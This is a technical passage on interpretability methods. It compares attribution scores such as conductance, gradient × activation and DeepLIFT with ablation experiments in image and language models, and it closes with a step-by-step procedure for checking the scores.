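Ablating one unit at a time causes a different mismatch. With both units at 1, the two single-unit effects add up to 2 for the product h₁·h₂ and to 0 for the redundant pair min(h₁ + h₂, 1). Scores from a method that satisfies completeness must add up to 1 in both networks, so they can't match the single ablations in either. Disagreement with ablation is good evidence of a wrong score only if the score and the ablation use the same baseline and the units interact little.

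### One filter at a time

In the May 2018 preprint of their conductance paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with ablation on 100 ImageNet images. They silenced a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which makes its ReLU output zero everywhere, and measured the drop in the top predicted label's pre-softmax score. For each image they tested the ten filters with the highest conductance, and repeated the process for the other measures. They ran a similar study on 100 sentences with a sentiment model. The table gives the correlations between scores and ablation effects.

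| | Image classifier | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient × activation performed best in both networks, although the preprint argues for conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues reply that ablating filters one by one is much like computing a discrete gradient, so the test artificially favours gradient × activation.

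The reply is half right. Gradient × activation and this ablation both compare a filter's activation with zero and leave the other filters in the layer unchanged. The only difference is that gradient × activation assumes the output has a constant slope with respect to that activation. Conductance starts from the filter's activation on a black image and changes all the filters' activations together, so the test puts it at a disadvantage.

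But gradient × activation can disagree with ablation even when they share a baseline, because it misses saturated units. A correlation of 0.92 would be unlikely if many of the tested filters were saturated, so it suggests that the score before the softmax responded almost linearly when a single filter was silenced. The sentiment model fits this explanation, because only a pooling step and a layer of ten neurons come between its filters and the final score.

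Gradient × activation is therefore the better choice for predicting the effect of deleting one filter from these networks. The test can't determine whether conductance correctly explains the rise in output relative to a black image, because the ablations never set a filter to its activation on that image.

The study also covered only about ten high-scoring filters per image, out of 5,484, so it couldn't reveal important filters that had scored near zero. Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose scores were all three times too large could still get a correlation of 1.

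Internal influence did badly for a different reason. It leaves out how much a filter's activation changed, and Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute its negative correlation in the sentiment model to word embeddings whose values are mostly negative.

### Removing several filters at once

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to silence before the image classifier changed its prediction. When they silenced high-conductance filters, they needed 3.7 on average. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead silenced the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only five images.

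This is strong evidence that conductance finds small groups of filters that the prediction depends on. The preprint reports no such count for gradient × activation, the measure that best predicted single ablations, so it doesn't show that conductance is the best way to find these groups.

Their feature-selection study tests the scores without ablation. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random sets. For each method, they scored the filters on about 30 images per label, kept the filters with the highest total for any label, and trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of those filters alone. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy on other images, over all four sets. Guessing would score 20%.

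| Filters kept | Activation | Internal influence | Gradient × activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 68.9 |
| 10 | 48.5 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 81.6 |
| 15 | 55.8 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 60.5 | 72.5 | 84.4 | 87.8 |

Conductance leads throughout, by 12 points with five filters and by 3.4 with 20. The gaps of a few points are less reliable. For the water vessels, the percentages are consistent with 82 test images, so one image is worth 1.2 points. Internal influence beat conductance by the same 1.2 points on this set with 15 filters.

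This test is a useful complement to ablation because it doesn't favour any method's baseline. But it measures whether a filter carries information about the label, and the network may not use that information. A filter could distinguish the dog breeds perfectly and still have no effect on the output.

The 2019 conference version keeps the feature-selection study but leaves out the ablation studies, including the count of 3.7 filters and the finding that gradient × activation predicted single ablations better than conductance did. Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced them with a second feature-selection test, in which a text model sorts questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number or a date. With five filters, accuracy was 86.6% for conductance, 80.6% for internal influence and 73.2% for gradient × activation. With 20 filters, all four methods scored between 91.4% and 93.6%.

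### Ablating to the baseline activations

In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues changed the ablation to match the scores. They used a small classifier of handwritten digits, with a black image as the baseline. In each of the classifier's two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their activations on the black image. They set these neurons to their black-image activations at once and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

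Conductance and DeepLIFT satisfy completeness, so both would predict the change exactly if the whole layer were replaced. The experiment measures how well they predict the change when only part of a layer is replaced. The table gives the average absolute error.

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
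| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

With the baselines matched, conductance and the plain gradient perform almost equally well. This suggests that the zero baseline caused part of the gradient's lead in the preprint, but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments also differ in the network, the measure of error and the number of units ablated together. Taking ten times as many steps didn't reduce conductance's error, so the error doesn't come from a coarse approximation of the integral.

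The near-tie is also partly due to the choice of output. Shrikumar and colleagues used scores from before the softmax to avoid saturation. Suppose the right digit scores 10 higher than its only rival, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. An ablation that cuts this lead to 6 lowers the probability by 0.002, and one that cuts it to 2 lowers the probability by 0.12. The second ablation has twice the effect of the first on the lead, but about 49 times the effect on the probability. The gradient of the probability at the original lead would predict a fall of only 0.0004 for the second ablation.

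They also subtracted the average score of all ten digits from each digit's score, so a neuron that raises every score equally gets no credit.

Averaging gradients along a path therefore brought no benefit for this network and output, but that doesn't mean one gradient is enough elsewhere. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the similar scores, and advise against gradient × difference in most cases because saturation can make its scores misleading.

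DeepLIFT's default settings reduced the error by 43% in the second layer and 8% in the first. In the fully connected layers, these settings use an extra rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +2 from one unit and −3 from another, and both contributions are 0 at the baseline. The neuron outputs 0, so the Rescale rule gives neither unit any credit. RevealCancel averages each unit's effect on the output over the two orders in which the contributions could arrive. The output rises to 2 and then falls back to 0 if +2 comes first, and stays at 0 if −3 comes first. The positive unit therefore gets a credit of 1 and the negative unit gets −1.

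Ablating the negative unit would raise the output by 2, and ablating the positive one would change nothing. RevealCancel is therefore off by 1 for each unit, while Rescale is exact for one and off by 2 for the other. Both have the same total error, so RevealCancel isn't guaranteed to predict ablations better in another network. DeepLIFT can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how the network is built. Shrikumar and colleagues give this as a reason DeepLIFT may not always be the better choice.

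### Pruning a layer in order of score

Lundstrom and colleagues tested whether average conductance identifies neurons that matter across a whole dataset. They ranked the neurons in two layers of ResNet-152, an image classifier, by their average conductance over the training images. The baseline was a black image and the output was the network's confidence in the correct label. They then zeroed more and more neurons in order of rank and measured accuracy on test images.

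Removing a convolutional layer's neurons in order from highest-ranked to lowest quickly destroyed the network's accuracy. Removing them in the reverse order generally preserved accuracy better than removing them at random. The random order is an important control because zeroing many neurons can do damage regardless of which ones they are.

In the dense second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that importance is spread evenly across this layer, which is plausible in a classifier with 1,000 categories. Averaging may also have hidden differences for particular categories, since a neuron that matters greatly for ten categories and hardly at all for the other 990 gets a small average score.

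Their next experiment supports this explanation. They averaged conductance over images of lemons only and pruned the same dense layer again. Removing the highest-ranked neurons first reduced accuracy on lemons much faster than on the median category. Random pruning had left accuracy on lemons well below the median, but removing the lowest-ranked neurons first left it above the median. The scores did contain information about the dense layer, but averaging them over all categories had removed most of it.

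When Lundstrom and colleagues kept the convolutional-layer neurons that ranked highest for lemons, accuracy on lemons became very high, while median accuracy across categories fell below its level under random pruning. This result needs more caution, because a damaged network that labels almost everything "lemon" would produce the same pattern. Counting how often the network wrongly answers "lemon" would show whether this happened.

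### Stability across prompts and tasks

A score that agrees with ablation on one prompt may not agree with it on the next. Méloux and colleagues tested this for EAP-IG. They created 100 new datasets from each original by sampling prompts with replacement, then used each new dataset to find a circuit. The overlap between two circuits, meaning the edges in both divided by the edges in either, averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. For circuits of equal size, this means they shared about 72% of their edges. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average.

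Part of this instability comes from the estimates. Exact patching effects vary between prompts, but estimates from edge attribution patching vary more, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean, so edges whose true scores differ by 5% will often be ranked in the wrong order. Small changes in score can then cause larger changes in the circuit, because the search leaves out an edge entirely if it scores just below the cutoff.

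Circuits were more stable on fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts, with overlaps of 0.790 and 0.799. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. The fresh-dataset result is surprising, since a fresh dataset should vary at least as much as a resampled one of the same size. The averages may not be fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement.

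They tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets before anyone calls it stable. This target is reasonable for large circuits but strict for small ones, since two 16-edge circuits that share 14 edges have an overlap of only 0.78.

Scores may be unstable across inputs because the model works differently on them, not because the scores are wrong. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, dividing the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. He scored every edge for each group and compared the rankings. The groups formed roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different family from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. Accuracy also differed, by more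 than 20 percentage points between some pairs of groups with the operand lengths reversed.

Sun takes this as evidence that the model hasn't learned one general method of addition. The match between circuits and accuracy is only a correlation, but it is a good reason to look at groups of prompts separately before averaging over them. If the scores change when a researcher resamples similar prompts, noise is the likely cause. If they are stable within each group and differ between groups, the model may be using different units for each group.

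Even stable units that pass an ablation test may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared how much accuracy on a task fell when its own circuit was removed with the average drop when another task's circuit was removed. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, but 29.4 points for circuits of individual neurons. The 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B included a head that mostly attends to the start of the text. Removing components like these could harm almost any task, so a large ablation effect doesn't prove that a component is part of the mechanism under study.

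Pooling can also hide units that matter on individual prompts. The same study found 256 autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B that ranked highly on at least half of the IOI prompts. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. The shared features probably encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

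### A checking procedure

These checks apply to the scores for a single input. The first ones are for errors in the calculation, and the later ones are about what the scores mean.

1. **Check the completeness gap.** Add up the scores in the layer and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). This works for conductance, a straight hidden path and DeepLIFT, but not for methods that don't satisfy completeness, such as EAP-IG. A gap means that the steps are too coarse or that a signal bypasses the layer.

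2. **Double the number of steps.** For G = h², with h going from 0 to 1, the Riemann sum gives 1.1 with ten steps and 1.05 with 20, so the gap halves. A gap that stays the same points to a skip connection. Individual scores should settle as well as their total, because errors in different units can cancel.

3. **Repeat with a second baseline.** If a unit's score changes greatly, any claim about it has to name the baseline. A unit that scores near zero only against the first baseline may have had the same activation there as on the actual input.

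4. **Ablate the whole layer to the score's own baseline.** For conductance, this means setting every unit to its activation on x′. The output should become F(x′). If it doesn't, the code has an error or a signal bypasses the layer, and smaller ablations won't be reliable tests of the scores.

5. **Ablate the top units one at a time, with the same baseline.** If a high-scoring unit has no effect, another unit may be doing the same job, or a single gradient may have overstated its effect. With conductance, the unit's activation may also have changed along the path and then returned to its baseline value.

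6. **Ablate units that scored near zero.** A large effect suggests saturation, or effects that cancelled in the estimate. Averaging gradients along the path can help with saturation, while a second-order correction is reliable only when the curvature is mild. When there are too many units to test individually, Kramár and colleagues recommend patching those with the largest estimates first, then patching random subsets of the rest. If one important unit remains, a random half will include it half the time, so ten random halves will all miss it with a probability of about 0.1%. A subset can still hide the unit's effect if it also contains units that push the output the other way.

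7. **Ablate units in groups.** If a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects, the units are probably redundant. If it is much smaller, they may work only in combination, like the factors of a product. Random groups with the same number and type of units show how much damage to expect from removing any group of that size.

8. **Repeat the ablations with another baseline.** A result that holds only for the score's own baseline may still be correct for that comparison, but it doesn't show that the network needs the unit in general. If an effect appears only with the new baseline, the replacement may have created activations that the network never normally produces. Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which uses the least harmful constant, can help separate this kind of damage from the loss of information.
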